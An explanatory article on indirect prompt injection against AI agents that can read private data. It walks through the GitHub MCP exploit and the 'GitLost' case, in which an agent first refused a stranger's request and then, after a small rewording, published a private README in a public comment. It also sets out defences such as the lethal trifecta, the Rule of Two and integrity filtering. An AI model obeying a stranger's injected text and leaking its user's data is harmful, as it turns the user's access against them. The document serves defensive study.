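# Treating outside input as untrusted when an AI agent can read private data: principles and the limits of current defences

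## Agents, private data and text written by outsiders

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as read a file, post a comment or fetch a web page. The agent has some freedom to choose which tools to call and when. People connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases and unpublished source code because much useful work needs that access. Many of these agents also read text written by outsiders, and a language model cannot reliably avoid treating that text as instructions. A stranger's message can therefore cause an agent to reveal private data that the stranger has no access to.

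Untrusted input is text whose author has no authority to direct the agent. It includes harmless text, such as a newsletter or an accurate bug report from a stranger.

The problem arises in ordinary deployments. On a code host such as GitHub, a triage agent reads the bug reports that strangers send to a software project, sorts them and replies. GitHub lists this job first among the uses of Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on a project. An email assistant reads incoming mail, which anyone who knows the address can send, and searches its owner's older correspondence to draft an answer. A customer-service agent reads a complaint and looks up the account it concerns in a database that also holds every other customer's account.

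### The agent loop

A model without tools can only produce text. It can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A model with tools can carry out those steps itself.

A loop replaces the person. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of calls.

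In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, which returns three failures. It requests the contents of two files, then an edit and a second test run, and reports that all three tests pass. The user typed one sentence, and nearly everything else that shaped the later steps came in through tools.

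Two features of the loop matter for security. First, text stays in the prompt after the model has used it. In Codex, as Bolin points out, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, so a stranger's sentence that entered at the second step is normally still there when the model writes a reply at the twentieth. Second, the agent produces more than its closing message to the user. A coding agent's product is often the code it has written or changed. An output channel is any route by which something the agent produces can reach someone else, including a sent email, a public comment, a file in a shared folder and even a request to a web address, since whoever runs that address can see what the request contained.

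### One sequence of text

Bolin also explains that on each pass, software converts the prompt into a sequence of tokens for the model to read. Tokens are short units of text, each represented by a number. The company's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's bug report all become parts of the same sequence.

Chat programs display separate speakers, but according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Special markers show where a user's turn opens and where the model's own turn begins. Models learn these conventions in training, so how a model tells speakers apart depends on how it processes the sequence. The markers also differ between models. In the guide's example, Mistral-7B-Instruct has markers for the start and end of a user's message, while Zephyr-7B, built on the same base model, has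 a marker for each speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If a programmer leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Commercial systems add more structure. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has one of four roles, which Bolin lists from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. None of them represents an outsider. Tool results have their own item type, which shows how the text arrived but does not record who wrote it, so a file by the project's owner and a file by a stranger come back from the same tool with the same mark. In Anthropic's development kit, the "UserMessage" type carries both tool results sent back to the model and anything the user adds while the loop is running.

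Long sessions can make it even harder to tell where text came from. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. In an early version, the model wrote a summary that became the new input. That summary could combine points from the user with points from a stranger's post without marking the source of either.

At most, markings in a model's input sequence show where a sentence came from. Developers train models to give weight to these markings, but nothing outside the model's own computation enforces them. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

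*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel, to older telephone networks. Those networks carried commands for the telephone switch on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could pass for a command. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, prevented this by moving the commands to a separate channel.

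### Connecting tools: MCP, tokens and scopes

An agent needs a way to reach the mailbox or the database, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for this. Its makers liken it to a USB-C port for AI applications. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026). Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the current version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users, but it does show that the standard is widely used.

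The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three parts. The host is the application that contains the model, the client is a connector inside the host, and a server is a service that offers data or tools. An MCP server for email might offer one tool for searching messages and another for sending them. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the host can put the list into the model's prompt. The MCP specification says tools are designed to be "model-controlled", which means the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's prompts. That context includes any text by outsiders that the agent has already read.

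Access to private data usually depends on a token, a credential that lets its holder reach certain data or perform certain operations and is typically a long string of characters. A token's scope is the set of data and operations it allows, which may be as narrow as reading a single project or as broad as reading everything its owner can see and making changes too. An MCP server can list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. A service that receives a valid token checks whether the token covers the request, but it ordinarily has no way to check whether the agent made the request because of the user's wishes or because of a sentence in a stranger's email. This is one reason security engineers favour least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs.

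The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification does not fill the gap either. It requires a host to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but it also states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, so whoever builds the application must enforce them.

An access token determines what an agent can do, but not whose wishes should count. A principal is a person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic's models should behave and names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes much the same scheme, in which instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, each with a level of authority. A stranger who sends an email is not a principal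 under either scheme, although the email enters the same sequence of text as the principals' instructions.

### Repositories, issues and pull requests

GitHub is a good example because agents there handle both private code and strangers' posts, and a public post has already led one of them to publish private code.

A repository stores a project's files and the history of every change to them. Anyone can read a public repository, while a private one is readable only with the owner's permission. Companies often keep both kinds under one account. For example, a company might make a library free and public but keep the commercial product built on it in a private repository.

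An issue is a post on a repository to report a fault or request a feature. Other people can reply in comments. Anyone with an account can normally open an issue on a public repository, and most open-source projects want this because strangers find a large share of the faults. A pull request is a proposal to change the repository's files. The contributor submits an altered version with an explanation, and the project's maintainers discuss it and accept or reject it.

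Strangers can both read and write in an issue thread on a public repository. The thread is therefore a source of untrusted input for any agent that reads it. An agent with permission to comment can also leak private data there, so an attacker needs no separate place to collect it.

With Agentic Workflows, a developer sets up an agent in a single file. The file's header sets the agent's permissions, its tools and the events that start it, and the body describes the task in ordinary language. The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs check anything it proposes to write before posting it. GitHub warns that "things can still go wrong" even with such precautions and careful supervision.

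### Prompt injection and the threat model

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator and user did not give. In the direct form, an attacker using the model types text meant to override the operator's rules. In the indirect form, the text is in material the agent reads for a task. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so, though the recruiter may never notice.

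The term prompt injection dates from 2022. Early research considered only the direct form, in which the attacker prompts the model. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker has no access to the model but leaves text where the model will later find it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built for the purpose. Their examples of what could go wrong included assistants that read email, hold personal data and can send messages. Such assistants were mostly hypothetical then but are now common.

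A user who talks a chatbot out of its rules mainly creates a problem for the operator. In indirect injection, the attacker is an outsider, and the victim is an honest user, because the agent uses that user's access against their interests.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing defences, states the usual threat model, meaning the assumptions about who is hostile and what they can do. Under this threat model, the user and the operator are honest, and nobody has tampered with the model or with the program that runs its tools. The content that the tools return is untrusted, because an outsider may have written it and the agent cannot tell from the text alone. The trust boundary therefore lies between the agent and the data it reads.

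The attacker in this model can only write something the agent will read, and has no password or token and has not broken into any system. Ma and colleagues let the attacker try repeatedly and see which attempts succeed, but the attacker cannot look inside the agent and does not know exactly what the user has asked for. In their benchmark, the attacker's goal can be any action the user did not request, such as a payment to the wrong account. Where private data is at stake, the goal is to have the agent send that data somewhere the attacker can read it.

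These assumptions leave out stolen tokens, dishonest employees and makers of malicious tools, which are real dangers with their own defences. The customer-service agent fits these assumptions when an employee runs it over incoming complaints, because the employee is the user and a hostile customer is an outsider. If customers chat with the agent themselves, a hostile customer is a user and the injection is direct, though other customers' records are exposed in both cases.

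Ordinary access control is poorly suited to stopping such an attacker because there may be no forbidden step to block. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes more generally that harm from agents can arise from a combination of authorised actions that are each harmless alone. A triage agent may have permission to open a private repository, because some faults can't be understood without seeing that code. It may also have permission to comment on public issues, because that is its job. With only these two permissions, it can leak private code by opening the repository and then posting what it read in a public comment.

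## How a public post led an agent to publish private code

In each of two published tests, researchers used a post that any stranger could have written to make an agent on GitHub copy private material onto a public page.

### The GitHub MCP case

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and submit pull requests in the repositories its user can access, which can include private ones. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed how an outsider could exploit this access.

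The software developer Simon Willison describes the test in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The outsider files an issue containing instructions for the agent in the user's public repository. The issue has no effect until the user asks an assistant, Claude in this test, to look at the open issues. The agent fetches the issue, treats the instructions in it as part of the task, looks through the user's other repositories and opens a pull request in the public one. In the test, that pull request revealed the names of the user's private repositories. An advisory from BeyondMachines, dated 27 May 2025, describes the same method being used to expose the data inside them.

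A pull request on a public repository is visible to everyone as soon as someone opens it, whether or not the owner accepts it. The user had asked the agent only to look at the issues, and the agent added the remaining steps because of what a stranger had written.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

The second case involves GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that can run with no user present. It runs agents inside GitHub Actions, a system that starts jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue or a code change. Developers have long used Actions to build and test software with fixed scripts. An agentic workflow replaces the script with an agent. The default agent is GitHub's own Copilot, and the alternatives include Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, according to the product's FAQ.

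The product began in GitHub Next, the company's research group. GitHub released it as a technical preview in February 2026 and a public preview in June, then made it generally available for every repository on github.com on 28 October. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub has not disclosed how many people use it.

GitHub expected prompt injection and designed for it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) sets out the principles of defending in layers, keeping secrets such as passwords away from agents, checking every write before it takes effect and logging everything. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover workflows in which the customer gives the agent direct write permission or adds custom jobs. The leak in the second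 case did not depend on either exception.

### GitLost

Noma Security published its finding on 6 July 2026, during the public preview, and named it GitLost. Noma rates the vulnerability "critical". The company sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the rating.

Levi, in *GitLost*, gives the configuration of the workflow that Noma tested:

- It started when someone or something assigned an issue, which on GitHub means naming a person to deal with it.
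- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could post a comment in response.
- The agent had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, both public and private.

Noma ran the test on its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague and asked for private material. Once the issue was assigned, the agent fetched the material and posted it as a public comment.

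The agent published two README files, which introduce a project, one from a private repository and one from a public one. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the request also covered a third repository, which was public and had no README. The private README held only a few words of test text, which mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces. The agent could have published other files that its token let it read, including longer or more sensitive ones.

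The agent refused the request at first but complied after a small rewording. Accounts differ on which safeguard failed. Expert Insights attributes the refusal to guardrails built into Copilot, while mcp.directory blames a separate job that scans the agent's proposed output. They also disagree about the model, since the configuration that mcp.directory quotes from the test repository names Claude Opus 4.6.

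That configuration declares read-only permissions and allows only one kind of write, a comment. The comment went out through safe outputs, GitHub's separate jobs for checking and posting what an agent proposes. As mcp.directory points out, these settings restricted which action the agent could take, but none checked whether the text of an approved comment came from another repository.

### Product flaw or misconfiguration

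Several developers objected that GitLost was not a vulnerability. In comments that mcp.directory quotes, they argued that the researchers had created a token covering private repositories, given it to an agent that answers public posts, and then blamed GitHub for the result.

GitHub's documentation supports the factual part of this. It says an agentic workflow can read other repositories if its author configures a personal access token that covers them. The agent's job does not receive a repository's stored secrets by default. A person had therefore set up the agent's access to private code.

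mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to create the condition it wants to test, and that what matters is how many organisations have a similarly broad token in a similar place. GitHub has released no figures that would answer this. The set-up is not far-fetched, though. GitHub documents workflows that coordinate several repositories as a normal use of the product, and when GitHub (2026) announced the public preview, it quoted a customer, the car retailer Carvana, on making changes "that span multiple repositories".

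Each side is right about a different part of the event. The agent could read the private file because its token gave broad access, and a customer can replace that token with a narrower one. The agent obeyed a stranger because models cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow, and no customer setting caused that. GitHub had safeguards for this situation, and they failed. "Misconfiguration" is a fair word for the token, but with a narrower one the agent can no longer consult private code when it answers a public question, and that access may be why someone gave it the broad token.

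The sources also conflict on who assigned the issue. Levi writes that a GitHub automation did, while mcp.directory reports that the researchers did it themselves. Either way, the assignment came from the researchers' own set-up, because Noma owned the repositories. A stranger normally cannot assign issues in someone else's repository, so a real attacker would have to find a project that assigns new issues automatically or wait for a maintainer to assign theirs. Neither is necessary if a workflow starts as soon as anyone opens an issue, and Levi reports that the attack worked the same way with other triggers.

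A real attacker might also face integrity filtering, which by default hides outsiders' posts from the agent on public repositories. But GitHub tells workflow authors to turn the filter off for triage workflows that need to read everyone's posts. The test configuration leaves the filter's level to be set when the workflow runs, so it does not show whether the filter was active.

GitHub has said very little in public. Noma told the company about the finding before publishing it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma did not think a code change could fix the problem and proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. When that article appeared in July, GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. On 30 July, Callahan (2026) wrote in *GitLost* that GitHub had issued no security advisory or public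 statement but had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. Callahan does not quote the updated text, so the change is best treated as unconfirmed. By September, the FAQ did advise authors to use least-privilege permissions and to carefully review any way they pass credentials to an agent's tools.

*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed exploitation of GitLost as of 7 September 2026. However, Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had observed related prompt injection attempts in public repositories.

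### The lethal trifecta

On 16 June 2025, three weeks after the GitHub MCP case and a year before GitLost, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described what such leaks have in common. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, warned against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. The warning rests on an argument with four premises:

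1. The agent can read private data.
2. The agent reads text that an attacker can write or influence.
3. The agent can send output to a place where the attacker can read it.
4. Text that the agent reads can steer what it does with its tools.

An attacker can obtain private data if an agent has access to it, reads untrusted text, can send data out, and can be steered by the text it reads. The first three conditions depend on how someone has set up the agent. The fourth is a property of the model that nobody can yet remove reliably, so Willison advises users never to let one agent meet all of the first three.

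The two GitHub cases support the premise about steering, though the combination does not guarantee a leak on every attempt. Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent, but the agent in GitLost refused at first. The researchers could vary the wording and try again, and they needed only one success. Willison distrusts filtering products for the same reason, because a persistent attacker still has good odds against a product that stops 95% of attacks. Neither test measured how often the attack succeeds, and developers have since released newer models, so the cases show that a leak is possible but give little indication of how many attempts it would take today.

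Removing the agents' access to private data would have stopped both leaks. If the agent in the MCP test had held a token limited to the public repository, it could have followed every instruction in the issue and revealed only public information. A Hacker News commenter quoted by mcp.directory proposed a similar general rule, that an agent should have no permission that the person using it lacks. Under that rule, a stranger could never have used an issue to reach Noma's private repository.

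In both tests, GitHub's access control kept strangers from opening the private repositories directly. The weakness was that the agent could read those repositories and also took requests from people who couldn't. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, therefore put it too strongly when he concluded that a private repository "was never a security boundary", only an organisational one that held while every reader was a human employee.

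Removing the untrusted text would also have worked. If the agents had read only posts by the project's own members, neither would have seen the instructions. But untrusted text is usually the hardest condition to remove on a public repository, and in both cases the agent's task was to read strangers' issues.

It is often easier to block the route by which data leaves. If the GitLost agent could only have chosen labels from a fixed list, it could not have published a file. If the agent in the MCP test had been unable to write publicly, it would have reported back to the user, who already knew the names of their own repositories. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated leaks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these leaks, usually by blocking that route. A vendor can do this for its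 own product, but not for a user who connects tools from several makers.

To stop an agent from leaking data, developers have to find and close every route by which the data can leave, and there are many. Willison points out that a tool can pass data to an attacker by loading an image or offering the user a link to click. In both GitHub cases, the data left through a public page on GitHub, where the agent was supposed to work, so a firewall that blocks unfamiliar web addresses would have let it through.

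The trifecta is also a coarse test because it checks only whether an agent has each ability. The GitLost agent could have commented safely on the public README, and the harm came from including the private README in the same comment. With secrecy labels, which record the private source a piece of data came from, a system can decide whether to allow each comment instead of banning them all.

### Meta's Rule of Two

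In October 2025 Meta published a design rule built on the same idea, the Agents Rule of Two. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs every property on the list, Meta's rule is that the agent should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Both agents in the GitHub cases had all of these properties, so the rule would have required someone to approve the public comment or the pull request before it appeared.

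The rule covers changes an agent makes even when it sends no data out, as well as leaks. Because of that breadth, Willison objected in November 2025 to a diagram in Meta's post that marked each pair of properties as safe. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. For example, a triage agent with access only to its own public repository could still close valid bug reports because a stranger told it to.

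A member of the Meta team replied that "sensitive systems" meant any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without access to such systems may act freely only somewhere like a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything important. Meta also changed the label in the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection but makes the rule somewhat less simple, because developers have to judge for themselves which systems are sensitive before counting properties. If a live issue tracker counts as sensitive, the triage agent that closes bug reports has all the properties and needs supervision. Otherwise, the rule allows the agent to run unsupervised, and the harm is still possible.

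### How common the pattern is

Two demonstrations cannot show how many projects are exposed. The nearest thing to a count is in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, by Wang, Hou and colleagues (May 2026). They use "agentic workflow" more broadly than GitHub does, for any GitHub Actions workflow that calls a ready-made AI component. They analysed 1,033 such components and found 13,392 workflows, from 10,792 repositories, that use components of this kind.

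The researchers then wrote a program that examines workflow files without running them. It marks text that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title or body, and traces whether that text reaches a model's prompt. It also traces the model's answer into later scripts, because an attacker who influences the answer can influence a script that acts on it. The program discards workflows with an effective check that keeps outsiders from starting the run. An instruction in the prompt to ignore injected commands does not count as a check, because the model receives it along with the attack.

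The program found a path for outsiders' text in 881 workflows. Effective checks blocked the path in 362, which left 519 potential vulnerabilities. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms.

In the study, "exploitable" means exploitable by an attacker who can post issues, comments or pull requests but cannot change the project's workflow files, settings or secrets. The reviewers confirmed a case when they found that such an attacker could influence what happens under the project's authority. Confirmation is a judgement about the workflow's design and does not mean that anyone carried out an attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack path may be hard to use in practice, for instance because a needed secret is unavailable or the workflow's runs fail.

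Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown, and the researchers prioritised 187 of these for disclosure. They found no private channel for reporting a vulnerability in 102 of the 187. When they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

The confirmed cases, in which an outsider can steer the workflow, make up 3.7% of the workflows, or about one in 27. In 391 cases the outsider's influence could reach an operation that writes to GitHub, such as adding a label or posting a comment. The study did not measure how many workflows could also read a private repository, as the one in GitLost could, so the share that meets every condition of the trifecta and could leak private data is unknown. It could be much smaller than 3.7%.

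Most of the confirmed cases do not involve an agent that chooses its own tools. In 393 of them, the component is GitHub's "ai-inference", which sends text to a model and returns the answer. The danger comes from what a later script does with that answer. Copying explains part of the total, since 93 of the reported workflows reused an old version of a template that GitHub has since changed.

The risk also varies greatly between components. About half of the 795 workflows in the sample that use ai-inference are confirmed cases, compared with 13 of the 5,212 that use Anthropic's Claude Code component, or about a quarter of one percent. People use the two components for different jobs, which may explain some of the gap. But Anthropic's component also has built-in controls on who can start it, which only 21 of the 1,033 components have. Few workflow authors add their own controls. Of the 881 workflows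 with a path for outsiders' text, 56 had an effective check written into the workflow itself.

The count may also be too low, because the program follows text that passes through the workflow file on its way to the model. It can miss cases where an agent fetches an issue with a tool while running, as the agent in the GitHub MCP test did. Wang and colleagues recommend a version of this arrangement as safer, in which the workflow passes only the issue's number and the agent retrieves the text through a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but the model still reads both in one sequence.

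## What it means to treat text as untrusted

Treating a stranger's text as untrusted means keeping it out of a workflow's own instructions and not letting it determine which data an agent reads, which tool it calls or who receives the result. Only a principal may decide those things, and only within that principal's own authority. The untrusted text may still inform what the agent says about it.

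Suppose a stranger reports that a program crashes when it opens large files. The maintainers have told their triage agent to label each new issue and to reply if details are missing. The agent can label the report "crash" and ask which version the stranger uses. It chooses that label because of what the stranger wrote, but the maintainers had already decided that it would read the issue, pick a label and reply in the same thread. If the stranger also asks for something from a private repository, the agent may tell the maintainers about the request but should not act on it.

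A developer can check a design by imagining the stranger's text replaced with any other text. The label and the wording of the reply may change, but the data the agent can reach, the tools it can use and the recipients it can send to should stay the same. The agent in the GitHub MCP case fails this check because an ordinary bug report would not have led it into the user's private repositories.

Taken literally, the principle is too strict for most work. Bug reports often name a file, and an agent that could not open it would be of little use, so the text has to influence what the agent reads. This is harmless if the agent can open only files in the public repository, since the stranger who wrote the report could already read them. In practice, a principal sets the limits and the text may affect choices within them.

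*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a formal rule that lets any text influence an action but allows the action only if every principal who influenced it has permission to take it. Software outside the model checks this. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. The report supplies the status but not the tool, the recipient or the record. The agent may make the update only if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it.

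Under this rule Ben's report could even determine who receives the data, provided Ben was allowed to send it to that recipient. In other cases the rule is stricter than the principle. Strangers ordinarily cannot label issues in someone else's repository, so an agent that had read a stranger's report could not label that report, which rules out much of triage. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that their method can block legitimate tasks, and they make no claim about how much useful work it allows. Their proof that no action exceeds anyone's permissions assumes that the system has correctly recorded who wrote everything that influenced the model.

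### Malicious text, banned phrases and warnings

Text is untrusted because of who wrote it. "Untrusted" is often confused with "malicious", which is a judgement about the text's content or its author's intentions. The issue in the GitLost test looked like a routine request from a colleague, and a real colleague might have been entitled to make it.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a rule based only on the text given to the model cannot always distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. They compare two runs in which the user's request and the document are identical, but the document's author has permission for the action that follows in one run and is an attacker without permission in the other. The rule must give the same result both times, so it either blocks a legitimate action or allows an unauthorised one. A developer could add the author's name to the prompt, but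 would then be relying on the model to act on it correctly.

Filtering for suspicious phrases is weaker still. David C advises caution about any such filter, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game" in which maintainers must keep deciding how much to block before false alarms make the system unusable. A legitimate issue that quotes a suspicious phrase to report a security fault could trigger a false alarm.

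A developer can also add a warning to the prompt, or mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version of OpenAI's rules, under which models should treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. That comes close to the principle itself, but it only works if the model follows the rule. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking outside text made injection harder. He recommends such techniques to reduce risk, but advises readers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

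### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website has a box where customers type an order number, and its carelessly written code inserts whatever they type into a prewritten SQL command. If a visitor types SQL instead of a number, the database may run it as part of the command. David C notes that one innocent-looking field can let an attacker extract or change an entire database.

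Parameterised queries prevent a database from running a customer's text as a command. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and sends the customer's text separately. The database works out what the command does from the programmer's part alone, then uses the customer's text only as a value to look up. If someone types a command into the order number box, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none. The programmer does not have to recognise attacks, because no text in the placeholder can change the command.

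InfoQ's report on GitLost compared prompt injection to SQL injection and concluded that the new problem required "the same systematic strategies and defenses". David C considers this comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

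The tasks people give agents make it even harder to separate data from instructions. A database can look up an order number without understanding it, but a triage agent has to understand a bug report, and the report's content should affect what the agent does next. Suppose a maintainer writes "sort out the open issues", and one issue includes the sentence "This only happens on Windows, and the attached log shows the error". The sentence describes the fault and also gives the agent a good reason to open the log. Whether such a sentence is data or an instruction depends on the task, so no marking could settle it in advance.

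A programmer can write code that copies a stranger's text from one place to another without letting a model read it, which is as safe as a parameterised query. But then the model cannot classify the text or answer it.

David C suggests thinking of the agent as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program that is tricked into using its special access for someone who lacks it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a model. Developers should plan these safeguards on the assumption that an attacker who can inject text can directly use every tool the agent can. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

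The history of SQL injection also suggests that a slow response could lead to years of break-ins. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software.

### Hard cases

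Whether text is untrusted depends on its author's authority, which is not always obvious.

A stranger might open an issue asking a project to repair a broken link in its manual. The maintainers would probably agree, but the issue is still untrusted because making a sensible request does not give the stranger any authority. If the maintainers have told their agent to propose fixes for faults in the manual, it may propose this fix on their authority. If they have asked it only to label issues, it should label this one and leave the link alone.

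An attacker who takes over a colleague's account is harder to deal with. Under the definition, the attacker's messages are untrusted, because the colleague has authority and the attacker has none. But the agent can't apply the definition here, because software can identify only the account, and every record will show a trusted author. The damage is limited by how much the agent would do for the real colleague.

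A merged commit can contain a stranger's text too. A commit is a recorded change to a repository's files, and merging adds it to the project. A maintainer who merges a stranger's translation of a help page has accepted the translation but hasn't agreed that sentences on the page may direct an agent, so the text remains untrusted as a source of instructions. It could be trusted as instructions if the stranger had changed a file of standing instructions for agents, and the maintainer had reviewed and merged the change for that purpose.

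Companies also store outside files, such as a supplier's manual or a customer's error log, in private repositories. The privacy setting controls who can read a file but doesn't indicate who wrote it. Such a file may need safeguards that keep its contents from leaking and from directing the agent.

A customer who chats with a company's agent is both a user and an outsider to the company. For example, they are allowed to see their own orders but not a neighbour's. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, the model's privileges drop to those of that party. For this agent, the company could issue a token that covers only the current customer's account. The customer could then type anything without reaching anyone else's data.

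The rule also applies when an employee runs an agent over incoming complaints. While the agent reads a complaint, it should be able to open only the account of the person who wrote it. GitHub states a related principle for its own agents, which must work with the permissions of the user who started them. That suits the customer's chat, but it is not enough for the complaints, because the employee can see every account.

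A user may tell the agent to "do whatever this document asks", trying to give the document the user's own authority. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat a similar case as depending on who wrote the document. An agent that follows a document the user wrote is following the user, but the same words are unsafe to follow if an attacker could have written them.

Users can delegate only the authority they have. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks developers' instructions above users', so a document that a user tells the agent to follow still cannot override the developer's rules (OpenAI, 2025). Buckley and Schroeder de Witt add that a safe delegation is explicit, limited and recorded. Telling an agent to follow every instruction in a document is explicit but sets no limit, and a user who has not read the document cannot have meant to approve everything in it. A careful design would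 let the agent follow, for example, the steps of an installation guide within a set of files and tools fixed beforehand, and would require it to ask the user before going further.

### Trusted by whom: GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub Agentic Workflows needs a rule that software can apply to thousands of posts without judging each one, so its integrity filtering uses the author's relationship to the repository and any sign that a maintainer has approved the post.

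A gateway, which is a program between the agent and GitHub, carries out the filtering. When the agent requests a list of issues, the gateway gives each returned item an integrity level and removes those below the workflow's minimum before the model sees them. It records every removal in a log. GitHub defines the levels as follows, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the project's main branch, whoever wrote them |
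| approved | Posts by the repository's owners, members and collaborators; pull requests on public repositories that come from a branch of the repository itself; everything in private repositories; recognised bots |
| unapproved | Posts by contributors, including those GitHub classes as first-time contributors |
| none | Everything else, including posts by people with no earlier connection to the project |
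| blocked | Anything by a user on the workflow's block list |

A workflow's author can set the minimum to any level except blocked. With a minimum of "approved", the agent sees approved and merged items. With "none", it sees everything except posts by blocked users.

This scheme settles some of the hard cases by convention. A stranger's text rises to the highest level once a maintainer merges it because, according to an earlier version of GitHub's documentation, someone has reviewed it. An outside file in a private repository counts as at least approved, presumably because only people with access could have added it. Both conventions are reasonable guides to quality, but they don't establish that the text's author has any authority over the agent.

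Maintainers can change an item's level in several ways. They can list trusted users, such as contractors, whose posts then count as approved. They can choose a label, such as "human-reviewed", that raises an issue to approved, and another that lowers an issue to none. An optional feature does the same with emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart raises an item to approved, while a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to none. Reactions count only from people whose own posts rank as approved or higher.

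The settings can conflict, as when a trusted contractor opens an issue that a maintainer has marked as unsuitable for agents. The gateway starts from the level the item would have without any of these settings and applies the first rule that matches:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level is none.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is at least approved.
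4. If the item has an approval label, the level is at least approved.
5. Otherwise, the level stays as it was.

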